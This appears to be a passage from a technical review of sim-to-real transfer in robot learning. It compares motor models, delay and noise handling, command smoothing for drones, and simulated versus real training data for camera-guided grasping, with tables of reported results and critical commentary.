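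The controller that performed best in Webots performed worst on the robot. Engineers often test controllers in a second simulator as a safe check before running them on hardware, but this check can mislead them if both simulators leave out the same effect.

The three-way comparison is good evidence that including friction helped, but weaker evidence against actuator networks, because the one tested had such limited data. Hu and colleagues also do not report the number of trials. Removing the seals from the whole robot and rerunning the original controller would have tested friction more directly, but the team kept the seals on to preserve the waterproofing. Friction equal to 1% of maximum torque seems a small amount to cause falls, although it was measured on an unloaded motor and gear friction usually rises with load.

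### Torque limits at high speed

Fast running depends on torque that motors can barely deliver. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, studied this limit on BlackPanther2, a four-legged robot of 36.5 kg. Its motors need two voltage components:

v_q = R i + N ω ψ

v_d = −N ω L i

Here i is the current that produces torque, ω the motor's speed, R its resistance, L its inductance, N its number of magnet pole pairs and ψ the strength of its magnets. The first component drives the current against the resistance and the opposing voltage. The second arises because the motor is turning under load. Both draw on the same supply, so the motor can operate only where

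v_q² + v_d² ≤ V_max²

Simple motor models leave out v_d. If a command needs 95% of the available voltage for v_q and 40% for v_d, a simple model allows it, even though the total is √(0.95² + 0.40²) = 1.03, or 3% more than the supply can provide. v_d grows with speed and current, so the error is largest when the robot is running hardest. The team's model also reduces torque at high currents, where the motor's iron saturates magnetically, much as in the Minitaur.

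Tao and colleagues compared motor models in MuJoCo, a different simulator from the one they used for training. They also compared training on speed commands chosen close to the robot's current speed with training on commands chosen from the full range.

| Motor limits in training | Speed commands in training | Top speed in MuJoCo (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | Close to current speed | 12.4 |
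| Model without v_d | Close to current speed | 11.7 |
| Same torque limit at every speed | Close to current speed | 11.0 |
| Full model | Full range | 11.0 |
| Same torque limit at every speed | Full range | 9.4 |

Ignoring the fall in torque reduced speed by 1.4 metres per second, and the less careful choice of commands reduced it by the same amount. Comparing only the best and worst rows, which differ in both respects, would have made the motor model's effect look twice as large as it was.

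All of these speeds come from simulation, and if MuJoCo used the same limits as the full model, the test would favour the controller trained on that model. On hardware, the team ran the full-model controller, which reached 13.2 metres per second on a treadmill and 11.65 outdoors. The torques and speeds recorded outdoors closely matched the simulated ones, even near the motors' limits. The full model is therefore accurate, but its advantage over the simpler ones is untested on this robot. Miller and colleagues did compare motor models on hardware, using Spot, but they also changed the reward slightly when they introduced the new model.

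### Parallel-link and hydraulic legs

Some legs carry both motors near the hip and move the knee through rods, which keeps the lower leg light. Simulators often treat such a parallel-link leg as a simple chain, with one motor at the hip and another at the knee. Converting the angles and torques between the two layouts is easy, but the inertia also changes. In the robot from *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms*, the knee motor turns by the sum of the hip angle q₁ and the knee angle q₂. The energy of the two spinning motors is therefore

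½ J₁ q̇₁² + ½ J₂ (q̇₁ + q̇₂)²

where J₁ and J₂ are the motors' inertias. When the hip moves, it has to turn both motors. The chain model assigns J₂ to the knee alone, so the simulated hip accelerates too easily. With the inertia of the rods included, the hip's total inertia in a typical walking posture was 0.0716 kg m², compared with 0.0406 in the chain model.

The researchers measured these values on the real leg and built two corrected simulators. The first corrected the motor inertia and damping, and the second also corrected the rods' inertia. They then trained controllers to walk in a circle and ran five laps with each training method. The gap in the table is the average difference between simulated and real velocity, as a percentage of the commanded velocity.

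| Training simulator | Velocity gap |
|---|---|
| Chain model | 17.3% |
| Chain model with wide randomization of the legs | 21.5% |
| Motor inertia and damping corrected | 15.7% |
| Motors and rods corrected | 9.9% |

Wide randomization varied the legs' mass by up to 30% and their inertia by up to 50%, but it did not add the missing coupling between hip and knee. The result supports using measurement rather than randomization when the simulator has the wrong structure. However, it concerns only the gap between simulated and real motion and doesn't show how well the robot walked. The five laps show how much a controller varies from run to run, but repeating the training could produce variation that they don't capture.

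A test with one foot on a force plate showed that comparing only simulated and real motion can miss errors in a motor model. The robot pitched its body up and down in place, and the simulated pitching rate matched the real one to within 5% for every training method. However, the error in the force under the foot was 27.1 newtons with the chain model, compared with about 10 newtons with either correction.

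In hydraulic legs, the joints can affect one another through the fluid. Hwangbo and colleagues warn that when several cylinders share one accumulator, a reservoir of pressurised fluid, a separate actuator network for each joint may not be accurate enough. They suggest one larger network for all the joints, but their own experiments used only electric motors.

### Learning a motor model without torque sensors

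Training an actuator network in the original way requires torque measurements, which few commercial robots provide. Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, developed a method that needs only joint positions and velocities. Their network adds a correction δτ to the simulated torque τ, and RL trains it to make the simulated joint move like the real one:

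f_sim(s, τ + δτ) ≈ f_real(s, τ)

Here, s is the joint's state and f gives its next state. The data came from square waves, sine waves and random torques, not from a trained controller.

The team applied the method to an arm on the back of a Unitree B2 four-legged robot. The arm has harmonic drives, compact high-ratio gears with friction and lag that are difficult to model. For a safe comparison, they fixed the arm to a stationary base, trained throwing controllers with six different methods, and ran them on hardware:

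- The unmodified simulator and two forms of randomization gave unstable motion, and the controller from the unmodified simulator failed to throw the ball at all.
- Fitted values for friction, damping and inertia gave promising throws in simulation that did not transfer as well. So did an actuator network of the original type.
- The new correction network gave the longest real throws and the smallest difference from simulation.

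This is the broadest hardware comparison of the remedies discussed here, but it tested an arm, not a walking leg. It was also unfair to the original type of actuator network, because the team had no torque sensors and estimated torque from motor current, which misses gear friction. The comparison therefore shows that the original method needs good torque data, but it does not show that the method is worse when it has such data.

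On the complete robot, whose legs relied on randomization, the controller threw a ball about 20 metres, slightly farther than in simulation. During development, two of the arm's links broke and a third bent because the athletic motions put more stress on them than the material could take. No motor model covers this kind of failure. The team then reinforced the arm.

### Making the motor match the simulator

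The remedies so far change the simulator. Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, change the low-level loop so that the real motor behaves like the simple one in the simulator. Their loop calculates how the simulated joint would respond to a command, sends the motor the torque that should produce this response, and corrects any deviation through feedback. The resulting joint angle is

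y = (1 + ΔP / (1 + P K)) F r + (P / (1 + P K)) d

where r is the target angle, F the response assumed in the simulator, P the real motor, ΔP the relative error in the engineer's model of it, K the feedback gain and d a disturbance such as friction. If K is large, both error terms shrink and y approaches F r. A further component, the disturbance observer, estimates d from the motor's current and speed and cancels it.

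The team tested four low-level control loops on a single joint and on a seven-joint arm that traced a figure of eight, with five trials each. It measured error as the average deviation from the simulated motion.

| Low-level loop | Single joint (radians) | Tip of the arm (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's default | 0.049 | 37 |
| Hand-tuned PD | 0.033 | 4.7 |
| New loop | 0.0026 | 2.6 |
| New loop with disturbance observer | 0.0018 | 1.3 |

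On the arm, replacing the default loop with an ordinary tuned PD loop removed most of the error. The measure also favours the new method, because the default loop is designed to reach the target angle rather than match the simulator's slower response.

The approach has limits on legged robots. A large K leaves little delay margin, so the loop has to run close to the motor, where latency is low. Yamamori's team ran theirs on the motor driver at 500 Hz. No feedback can produce torque beyond the motor's limit, so the method could not have solved BlackPanther2's problem. It also assumes that each joint has constant inertia, which is reasonable with the team's gear ratios of 99 and 502 but not with the low-ratio motors in many walking robots. A humanoid walked with the new loop, but the team did not test it with another loop. Varying the joints' stiffness more than sixfold in training may also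 have contributed.

Yamamori and colleagues also compared their loop with ASAP, a 2025 method for agile motion on humanoids such as the Unitree G1. ASAP records the real robot's motion under a controller, then learns a correction to the controller's commands that makes the simulator reproduce that motion. The controller then trains further in the corrected simulator. In the team's version for the arm, the corrections were larger than the original commands and destabilised training. The arm performed little better than with the manufacturer's default loop.

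That result provides little evidence about ASAP on a humanoid. The team fitted the correction to predictions one step ahead, while *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* associates ASAP with a horizon of 20 steps. In that paper's simulations, learned corrections fitted one step ahead did consistently worse than those fitted over 20 steps, and sometimes made the controller worse than it was without one.

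### Choosing a remedy, and the failure on Digit

The same paper tested which kind of correction suits which kind of error. The researchers altered a simulated Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, and treated the altered version as the real robot. When they changed only joint friction and inertia, fitting those values restored nearly all of the lost performance. Neural corrections to the commands or torques at best did not help, because they had far more parameters to fit. When the researchers instead added a spring to one joint, fitting friction and inertia failed badly, while the neural corrections worked. Fitting physical values is the better choice when the engineer knows which effects matter, and a learned model is better when the equations omit an important effect.

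The team then tied a spring to one leg of a real Go2 and used 64 four-second recordings of its movement to learn a torque correction for the affected joint. When commanded to walk forwards at 1 metre per second for four seconds, the original controller missed the intended distance by 2 metres, while the controller retrained with this correction missed it by 0.18 metres. The original controller failed completely when commanded to walk to its left at that speed, but the retrained one succeeded, even though the recordings contained only slower steps in that direction. However, the retrained controller also had extra training, and the hardware test did not include a controller given the same extra training in the uncorrected simulator.

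The method failed on the Digit humanoid because the robot fell whenever it walked backwards, so it provided no usable recordings of that motion. The Go2 could at least step slowly to its left, and recordings of the Saturn Lite walking backwards were enough to train it to walk forwards on flat ground.

Recordings of the falls would not have solved the problem. The learning method searches for any correction that makes simulated data resemble real data, so it can match a fall by making the simulated robot fall for an unrelated reason. Falls also vary greatly. Training usually ends an episode once a fall is unavoidable, so the network gets little training in such states and its commands there are erratic.

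Motor tests that do not need a working controller avoid this problem. Tan's team used voltage spikes, Hwangbo's used hand-designed foot motions, and Fey's used waves and random torques. The Digit experiment did not identify why the robot fell. Similar tests could show whether Digit's motors differ from their simulated versions, but they would not help if the falls have another cause, such as the contact between foot and floor.

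## Experiments on delay, sensor noise and oscillation in fast robots

A simulator with a good motor model can still have the wrong sensor noise or timing. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how much noise a simulator should contain. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled cylindrical robot 5.8 centimetres across, with eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects and measure ambient light.

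The team used artificial evolution instead of reinforcement learning. A program scored 64 random neural networks in simulation, then repeatedly bred from the better ones and replaced the worse ones. One task was to move quickly around a small arena without hitting obstacles, and the other was to drive towards a desk lamp. For each task, the team ran evolution five times each with no simulated noise, the noise level measured on the robot, and double that level. They copied the 30 resulting controllers to the robot and marked each out of ten for how well it behaved in simulation, and again for how closely the robot's behaviour matched the simulation. The table gives the averages.

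| Simulated noise | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

In a simulation without noise, one controller learned to circle the arena by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off this path. Because the network ignored the sensors on one side, the robot then hit obstacles.

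Too much simulated noise caused a different failure. One lamp-seeking controller used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both readings fell just short of the level needed to turn the wheels. In simulation, the doubled noise occasionally pushed both readings over that level at once, which moved the robot forward. The real sensors had too little noise for this, so the real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

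These two explained failures are stronger evidence than the averages, because the team marked the behaviour by eye and the marks varied widely within each group. The lamp-seeking controller that relied on noise scored 2 for how well its behaviour on the robot matched the simulation. Without that controller, the double-noise group would average 6.25, higher than the group with no noise. Jakobi and colleagues warn that the Khepera is probably far easier to simulate than many other robots.

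### Delays that vary

Latency on a real robot changes from moment to moment, for example when other programs compete for the processor. Engineers call this variation jitter. Sandha and colleagues studied timing on the DeepRacer, a one-eighteenth-scale model car that steers using camera images. They trained one group of controllers with latencies drawn at random from 10 to 120 milliseconds. They trained a second group the same way but also gave it the current latency and the time between camera images as inputs.

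The team then added delay on the real car. At each latency, three networks from each group attempted 24 laps in total.

| Latency | Laps completed, latency unknown | Laps completed, latency known |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 20 | 20 |
| 60 ms | 11 | 17 |
| 100 ms | 7 | 13 |

All three latencies were within the training range, so unfamiliar delays do not explain the losses. A controller that isn't given its latency must drive the same way at short and long delays. In simulation, the controllers that were given the latency drove more slowly as it rose, mainly on curves, while the others kept the same speed. With so few laps, the difference at either 60 or 100 milliseconds could be chance, but both differences were in the same direction.

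In the car experiment, latency was constant within each condition, and only the time between images varied, from 25 to 45 milliseconds. Sandha and colleagues tested latency that changes at every step only on simulated running robots, where giving the controller the latency again helped.

Leaving delay out of training altogether hurts performance more. One of the simulated robots, whose controller had trained without delay, failed at latencies of about 8 milliseconds or more. Sandha and colleagues also cite a robot-arm experiment by Peng and colleagues in which removing random delays from training cut the success rate on hardware from 89% to 29%.

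Drone developers report similar problems. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) describes a four-propeller drone that lands on wheels. Its controller worked on hardware only after the team added a 20-millisecond observation delay and a motor model to the simulator, but the team does not separate their effects. In *FlightBench* (2024), training with random latencies of 25 to 50 milliseconds improved success and progress by more than 50% for two navigation methods. That test used communicating programs with about 45 milliseconds of delay, not free flight.

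A simulator with a single delay may also be too simple. *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) measures three delays on the real machine: one before the actuators respond, one in the joint sensors, and one in the software that estimates velocity. Its simulator then applies each delay to the signals it affects.

### Jerky commands, hot motors and wasted power

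Some controllers already oscillate in simulation. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a simulated task that has no noise, delay or inertia. The controller receives its distance from a target and chooses how far to move. The best command is to move exactly that distance, but controllers trained with RL tended to learn large moves in either direction, which made the system oscillate around the target.

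On a real drone, rapid changes in commands heat the motors and waste power. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that they strain the rotors and reduce control over the aircraft. Simulators usually leave out these effects, so they do not lower the controller's score.

Mysore and colleagues studied the problem on a drone whose controller turns a pilot's commanded rotation rates into motor commands. An earlier neural controller for it, Neuroflight, tracked the commands well but could overheat the motors. Their remedy, called CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), subtracts two penalties from the training objective J:

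J_CAPS = J − λ_T ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖

Here π(s) is the network's command in state s, and s̄_t is the state s_t plus a little random noise. The temporal penalty, with weight λ_T, discourages large changes in the command from one step to the next. The spatial penalty, with weight λ_S, discourages different commands in nearly identical states, so sensor noise has less effect. It also limits the network's gains, and lower gains generally tolerate more delay.

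The team measured the roughness of the commands as

Sm = (2 / (n f_s)) Σ M_i f_i

where M_i is the strength of the command signal at frequency f_i, n the number of frequencies and f_s the sampling rate. Fast oscillations therefore count for more than slow ones. The table shows results from real flights, with roughness multiplied by 1,000. PID is a conventional controller that adds a correction for accumulated error to the PD formula.

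| Controller | Tracking error (degrees/s) | Current (amps) | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| Both penalties (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS used 79% less current than Neuroflight but tracked less accurately. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalties, because Neuroflight also had a more elaborate reward, and its row is for the single best network rather than an average of ten. The last three rows compare the penalties with each other more fairly.

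Neuroflight was already rough in simulation, with a roughness score of 3.23 against 0.29 for PID. The controllers trained with only the temporal penalty were smooth in simulation, scoring 0.056, but their roughness was about 20 times higher in flight. This supports the team's prediction that temporal smoothing alone would be more sensitive to differences between the simulator and the drone.

Too much smoothing can reduce a controller's performance. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes Grad-CAPS, a variant of CAPS that targets zigzags in the command rather than every change. In two tracking tests, CAPS produced the least fluctuation but had lower average rewards (−18.6 and −20.7) than Grad-CAPS (−14.3 and −14.2).

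A controller may complete its task even when its commands change abruptly. Jin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 2.09 kg drone to pick up and deliver objects with a hook. When they removed the penalty on abrupt thrust changes, the real drone still made the delivery, but its thrust fluctuated much more, and recording only success would not have shown this.

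Racing drones show that learned controllers need not be slow and cautious to transfer to hardware. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes a drone that beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in April 2025. The team trained its two fastest controllers with a penalty on command changes and its most reliable one, which succeeded in 88% of 43 flights, without that penalty. Real lap times closely matched simulated ones, but simulated crash rates were less accurate because the simulator did not accurately model errors in the drone's camera-based position estimates.

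### What small drones need for zero-shot transfer

*What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of smoothing commands on a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone. The drone flew figures of eight with top speeds of 0.6, 1.6 and 2.5 metres per second. The table shows its average horizontal distance from the target in millimetres. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and snap is the rate at which jerk changes.

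| Smoothing method | Slow | Normal | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise changes in command | 16 | 28 | 51 |
| Penalise large commands | 44 | 66 | 110 |
| Penalise jerk | 24 | 47 | Failed |
| Penalise snap | 26 | Failed | Failed |
| Penalise acceleration | 183 | 329 | Failed |
| Cut off extreme commands | 35 | 77 | 310 |
| Low-pass filter | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Penalising changes in command, much like the temporal penalty in CAPS, worked best at every speed. The team tuned each penalty separately, which makes the comparison fairer, but flew only one trained network per setting. Some fast flights failed when the penalty was too weak, and the drone could not turn sharply enough when it was too strong.

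A low-pass filter, which blends each command with the previous one, can fail as a remedy for rapid oscillation. Mysore and colleagues explain that a filter changes how the machine responds to commands, so a network trained without one may overcorrect. In their simple simulated task, some filters caused slight overshoot and one caused a complete loss of control.

Chen and colleagues also tested system identification and domain randomization. With measured values for mass, inertia, motor response time and thrust, the average error was 28 millimetres. Varying any one of these during training raised the error to 34 to 41 millimetres when the variation was up to 10%, and to 50 to 66 millimetres when it was up to 30%. But when simulated thrust was set 30% too high, randomization cut the error from 107 millimetres to 35. When the simulated mass was 30% too high, the drone failed with or without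 randomization.

In *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless*, Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues (2026) reached a different result with a newer version of the drone. They measured its motors and thrust, then trained controllers with different amounts of randomization. A randomization setting of 1 varied mass by up to 10%, and inertia, motor response and thrust by up to 20%. It also varied the centre of gravity and the measured tilt.

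| Amount of randomization | Average hover error (mm) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 285 |
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 43 |
| 1.5 | 71 |

Both too little and too much variation hurt performance, as in the 1995 experiment. The drone's standard PID controller, with an error of 28 millimetres, was more accurate than any of the learned controllers.

The two drone experiments conflict less than they first appear to. In the newer one, the error without randomization was mainly vertical, and Gräfe and colleagues suspect that small errors in mass and thrust caused it. Chen's team measured only horizontal error, so their test would have missed most of this effect. They also found that mass and thrust are the values that matter most.

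Chen and colleagues also found that larger training batches improved real flights even after simulated performance had stopped improving, so they could not have identified the best batch size from the simulated score. Running the controller at 50 rather than 100 commands per second roughly doubled their drone's tracking error on the figures of eight, but hardly changed it on a fast five-pointed star or a random zigzag. Slower updates mean older measurements and longer waits between corrections, but the drone remained stable at the lower rate.

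### A humanoid start-up oscillation with two causes

Menlo's *Practical Issues in Policy Deployment* describes a humanoid robot whose legs oscillated severely when its walking controller started. The developer's own account explains how two faults combined, but it does not include measurements of the oscillation or the number of trials.

One fault was that the simulator's PD gains gave the joints too little damping, so each joint tended to overshoot its target. The network learned to control joints that behaved this way, and its commands produced similar motion on the robot. Matching the real gains to the simulated ones could not have solved this problem, because the simulated gains were unsuitable.

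The other fault was in the communication between the computer and the motors over a shared line called a CAN bus. The computer requested each motor's state in turn, but the replies could arrive in a different order. The network therefore received outdated and misordered joint readings, and its corrections for movements that were no longer happening made the legs oscillate further.

The robot walked properly only after Menlo had both changed the gains and fixed the message order. Neither change was enough alone, and adding more terms to the reward had not solved the problem either.

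An engineer who tried each fix alone and undid it when the shaking continued would have wrongly ruled out both causes. The two faults also make each other worse. In the stiff 1 kg example from control theory, cutting the damping gain from 100 to 20 reduces the delay the loop can tolerate from 12.9 to 7.6 milliseconds. Outdated readings may therefore make a poorly damped joint unstable even when a well-damped one would stay stable.

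Menlo now tests its software with simulated motors that reply after random delays of about 0.4 to 2 milliseconds. These tests exposed timing faults in the control software before the team ran it on the robot.

### Telling delay, jitter, noise and bad gains apart

Recordings of a shaking joint may look much the same whichever of these faults causes the shaking. The frequency can help identify the fault, but Mysore and colleagues found that neural controllers often oscillate across many frequencies, with no clear peak.

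UniLab's *Sim-to-Real Troubleshooting*, a guide for users of a robot-training toolkit, begins by advising engineers to check that the motor gains match those used in training, that training included enough latency, and that simulated velocity noise is as large as the real noise. It recommends retraining with one and a half times the measured latency. These are a developer's rules of thumb, and the guide gives no trial results to support them.

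If the comparisons are inconclusive, tests on the robot can isolate parts of the loop. The tests in the table are based on how feedback works. The robot should hang from a stand during any test that moves it.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bad gains | Turn off the network and command a small step at one joint | The joint repeatedly swings past its target |
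| Constant delay | Time the sensor's response to a brief motor pulse, then add that delay to the simulator | The simulated robot begins to shake at a similar frequency |
| Jitter or misordered messages | Number and time-stamp the messages, then deliver them in order with the same longer delay | The shaking stops even though the average delay is longer |
| Sensor noise | Turn off the motors, keep the robot still and run the network on live sensor readings | The commands fluctuate although nothing is moving |

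The noise test works because the commands cannot move the robot, so neither delay nor gains can sustain an oscillation. In the gains test, the engineer should repeat the step command in simulation. If only the real joint overshoots, the simulator is missing something, such as delay inside the motor's control loop. If the simulated joint overshoots too, the training gains may be too weakly damped, as Menlo's were.

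Making the delay constant can test whether jitter, the variation in delay, is causing a robot to shake, and it can also fix the problem. Sandha and colleagues cite a drone controller that always waited 2 milliseconds, although its network needed only 0.8. But the extra delay can also cause shaking, so jitter may still be the original cause even if the shaking continues.

Drones are harder to test on a stand. In *E2E-Fly*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) instead fly a real drone in an empty room while a simulator supplies images of virtual obstacles. The test includes the real motors and communication delays, but a mistake is less likely to cause a collision.

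Several faults can occur together, so engineers should keep each justified fix in place while they look for other faults. Once the robot is steady, they can reintroduce the faults one at a time to see which cause shaking on their own.

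## Simulated against real training data for camera-guided grasping

The walking robots and drones in the last two sections mostly sense their own joints, tilt and speed. An arm that picks objects out of a bin by camera acts on images, so its simulator must reproduce images accurately as well as motion. Between 2015 and 2018, several teams avoided this problem by training arms on tens or hundreds of thousands of real grasps. Those teams did not test simulation-trained controllers on their robots, so their choice is not evidence that such controllers fail. Two other experiments did test simulation-trained controllers on physical robots.

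### What the simulator has to get right

Simple renderers poorly reproduce the lighting, shadows, textures and reflections that affect a colour image. Bousmalis, Irpan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Using Simulation and Domain Adaptation to Improve Efficiency of Deep Robotic Grasping* that simulated colour images usually differ from real ones far more than simulated depth images do. A depth image records how far away each point is, so changing the colour of the table hardly alters it. However, *Physical AI* mentions that depth cameras can have missing readings on shiny or transparent surfaces.

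The camera's position matters too. The controller learns how far to move the gripper towards an object at a given place in the image, and that distance changes if the real camera is a few centimetres from its simulated position.

Once the fingers touch an object, the outcome depends on friction, weight and weight distribution, which a camera doesn't measure. Soft objects also change shape under pressure. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues found that their robot arms had learned to pick up sponges and paper tissues by pressing one finger into the middle and placing the other at the side. A simulator that treats every object as rigid cannot teach this grasp, because the finger would have to pass through the surface.

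### Training on real grasps

In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) had Baxter, a two-armed research robot, try random grasps on a cluttered table while a force sensor in its gripper recorded which ones worked. Only 8% of the first 40,287 attempts succeeded. They trained a network on these results to score 18 possible gripper angles at any point in the image, then used it to guide another 7,307 attempts, of which 38% succeeded. Retraining on about 2,000 of these guided grasps improved the network's predictions more than adding 20,000 random grasps had.

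Pinto and Gupta collected real grasps mainly because they distrusted human labels. Most objects have too many good grasps for a person to mark them all, and people favour handles even when a cup is just as easy to lift by its rim. They also cited earlier doubts about how well simulation matches the unstructured real world.

Levine and colleagues at Google used between 6 and 14 robot arms at a time. Their network takes a camera image and a proposed gripper movement, and predicts the probability that the grasp will succeed. The controller scores 64 random movements, draws new ones around the best six, and repeats this before it carries out the highest-scoring movement. It takes a new image two to five times a second, so it can correct its errors. In 100 attempts on unfamiliar objects, it failed 20 times. A version that took one image and then moved without further feedback failed 43 times.

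When the arms had to empty a bin, the failure rate over the first 30 grasps fell from 47.5% with roughly the first eighth of the training data to 17.5% with all of it. Levine and colleagues argue that grasps recorded by robots in everyday use would be the best training data, because they would match the conditions of use most closely.

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) replaced the one-grasp prediction with reinforcement learning, rewarding the arm only if it held an object at the end of an attempt of up to 20 steps. The controller learned to push objects apart before grasping and to try again when one slipped. The team wanted the controller to handle unfamiliar objects, which requires experience with many different ones. The arms could collect and label that experience without a person watching.

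| | Robots | Real grasps | Time | Success on unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and Gupta | 1 | 50,000 | 700 hours | 66% |
| Levine and colleagues | 6 to 14 | 800,000 | 2 months | 80% |
| Kalashnikov and colleagues | 7 | 580,000 | 800 robot hours over 4 months | 87% |
| The same, with further practice | 7 | 608,000 | Not stated | 96% |

The teams used different test objects and hardware, so better training explains only part of the rise. In a fairer comparison, Kalashnikov and colleagues retested Levine's method on their own arms, where it succeeded 78% of the time. The figure of 800 robot hours implies a grasp every five seconds, which seems too fast for a camera-guided attempt. It may count hours during which all seven arms were running, in which case each grasp took about 35 seconds.

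Kalashnikov's team built a simulator, in which the method reached 95%, but used it only to choose the design. Some of these choices helped in both settings. Giving the network the gripper's height and whether it was open, in addition to the image, raised success from 81% to 95% in simulation and from 53% to 70% on the real arms. Clipped double Q-learning, a safeguard against overrating uncertain actions, made little difference in simulation but raised real success from 63% to 81%. The team's explanation concerns the training data rather than the simulator's physics or images. The simulated arms kept producing fresh data during training, while the real ones learned from stored data, where overrated actions are harder to correct.

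### What simulation achieved on the same type of arm

Bousmalis and colleagues kept Levine's method and varied the training data. The real data were about a million grasps that Levine's team had recorded on six Kuka arms, and the simulated data came from up to 2,000 virtual arms. Controllers trained on the simulated data succeeded in 70% to 90% of simulated grasps.

A controller trained only on simulated images succeeded in 23.5% of 612 attempts on the real arms. This is no better than random movements, which succeeded in 31 of 100 attempts in Levine's 2016 tests on other arms. Randomizing the simulated textures, colours and lighting raised the success rate to 36.0%.

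The team then adapted the simulated images with GraspGAN, a pair of networks trained against each other. One alters each image to look like a photograph, and the other is trained to distinguish the altered images from real ones. Further penalties keep the arm and objects in place, because if an object moved, the image would no longer match the recorded outcome of the grasp.

The table shows real-world grasping success for each amount of real training data. The grasp counts are approximate because the team counted images, about nine per grasp. Training for every entry in the last two columns also used about 8 million simulated images.

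| Real grasps | Real data only | With unaltered simulated images | With adapted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.5% | 63.4% |
| 10,000 | 31.1% | 39.9% | 60.0% |
| 20,000 | 35.5% | 58.4% | 68.5% |
| 100,000 | 62.8% | 65.2% | 70.7% |
| 200,000 | 64.9% | 69.6% | 74.1% |
| 1 million | 67.7% | 73.6% | 76.7% |

Training on 20,000 real grasps plus adapted simulated images worked as well as training on a million real grasps alone. Unaltered simulated images were nearly useless on their own, but adding them to 200,000 real grasps also matched the result from the full million. Simulated data still helped when the team used every real grasp it had. Each figure has a sampling error of about plus or minus four percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

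GraspGAN reached the 63.4% in the top row without labels showing which real grasps had succeeded, but it still learned what real images look like from all 9 million of them. Robots had to make the grasps to produce those images, and they labeled the results automatically, so doing without the labels saved little work. The team also used a separate set of 94,000 real images, from about 10,000 grasps, to choose the best version of each controller, so even the controllers trained without real grasps depended on some real data.

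James, Wohlhart and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim*, removed the need for real training images by translating in the opposite direction, from real to simulated. Their method, RCAN, renders each simulated scene twice, once with random textures and lighting and once in a plain standard style, and trains a network to turn the random version into the plain one. On the robot, the same network processes the camera image like another random version, converting it to the plain style the grasping controller was trained on.

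The controller used QT-Opt's learning algorithm, so the team could compare its results with those of Kalashnikov and colleagues. Each Kuka arm attempted 102 grasps of unfamiliar objects.

| Initial training | In simulation | On the robot | After 5,000 more real grasps | After 28,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulator | 99% | 21% | 30% | – |
| Mild randomization | 98% | 37% | 85% | – |
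| Medium randomization | 98% | 35% | 77% | – |
| Heavy randomization | 98% | 33% | 85% | 92% |
| RCAN | 99% | 70% | 91% | 94% |
| 580,000 real grasps | – | 87% | 85% | 96% |

RCAN with 5,000 real grasps did slightly better than QT-Opt with 580,000, so simulation replaced about 575,000 real grasps. Randomization alone came close, at 85%. Before this extra practice, the controllers trained with and without randomization had performed almost equally badly, so the initial test on the robot badly understated the benefit of randomization. James and colleagues suggest that randomization forces the network to learn general visual features, which then adapt quickly to real images.

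The researchers did not train a controller on the 5,000 real grasps alone. Such a controller would probably have done poorly, since adding those grasps raised the success rate of the controller trained in the plain simulator only from 21% to 30%.

Both experiments suggest that images were the main problem. The plain simulator and RCAN used the same simulated physics, but translating the images raised real success from 21% to 70%, recovering 49 of the 78 percentage points lost in transfer. Errors in friction and contact may account for some of the rest, as may faults in the translated images. James and colleagues saw the arm lose most of its ability to try again after an empty grasp, because a smudge in the translated image could look like a small object between the fingers. The ability returned after practice on real grasps, when the network could learn to rely more on the original camera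 image it also received.

Bousmalis and colleagues tested how the choice of simulated objects and physics affected grasping. When the training data also included 100,000 real grasps, controllers trained on random shapes built from blocks succeeded in 72% to 75% of grasps, while those trained on realistic models of household objects and vehicles succeeded in 69% to 70%. Varying the simulated mass and friction made no clear difference. The real data may have hidden some errors in the simulated physics, but realistic objects were evidently not essential.

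### Depth images and simpler grasps

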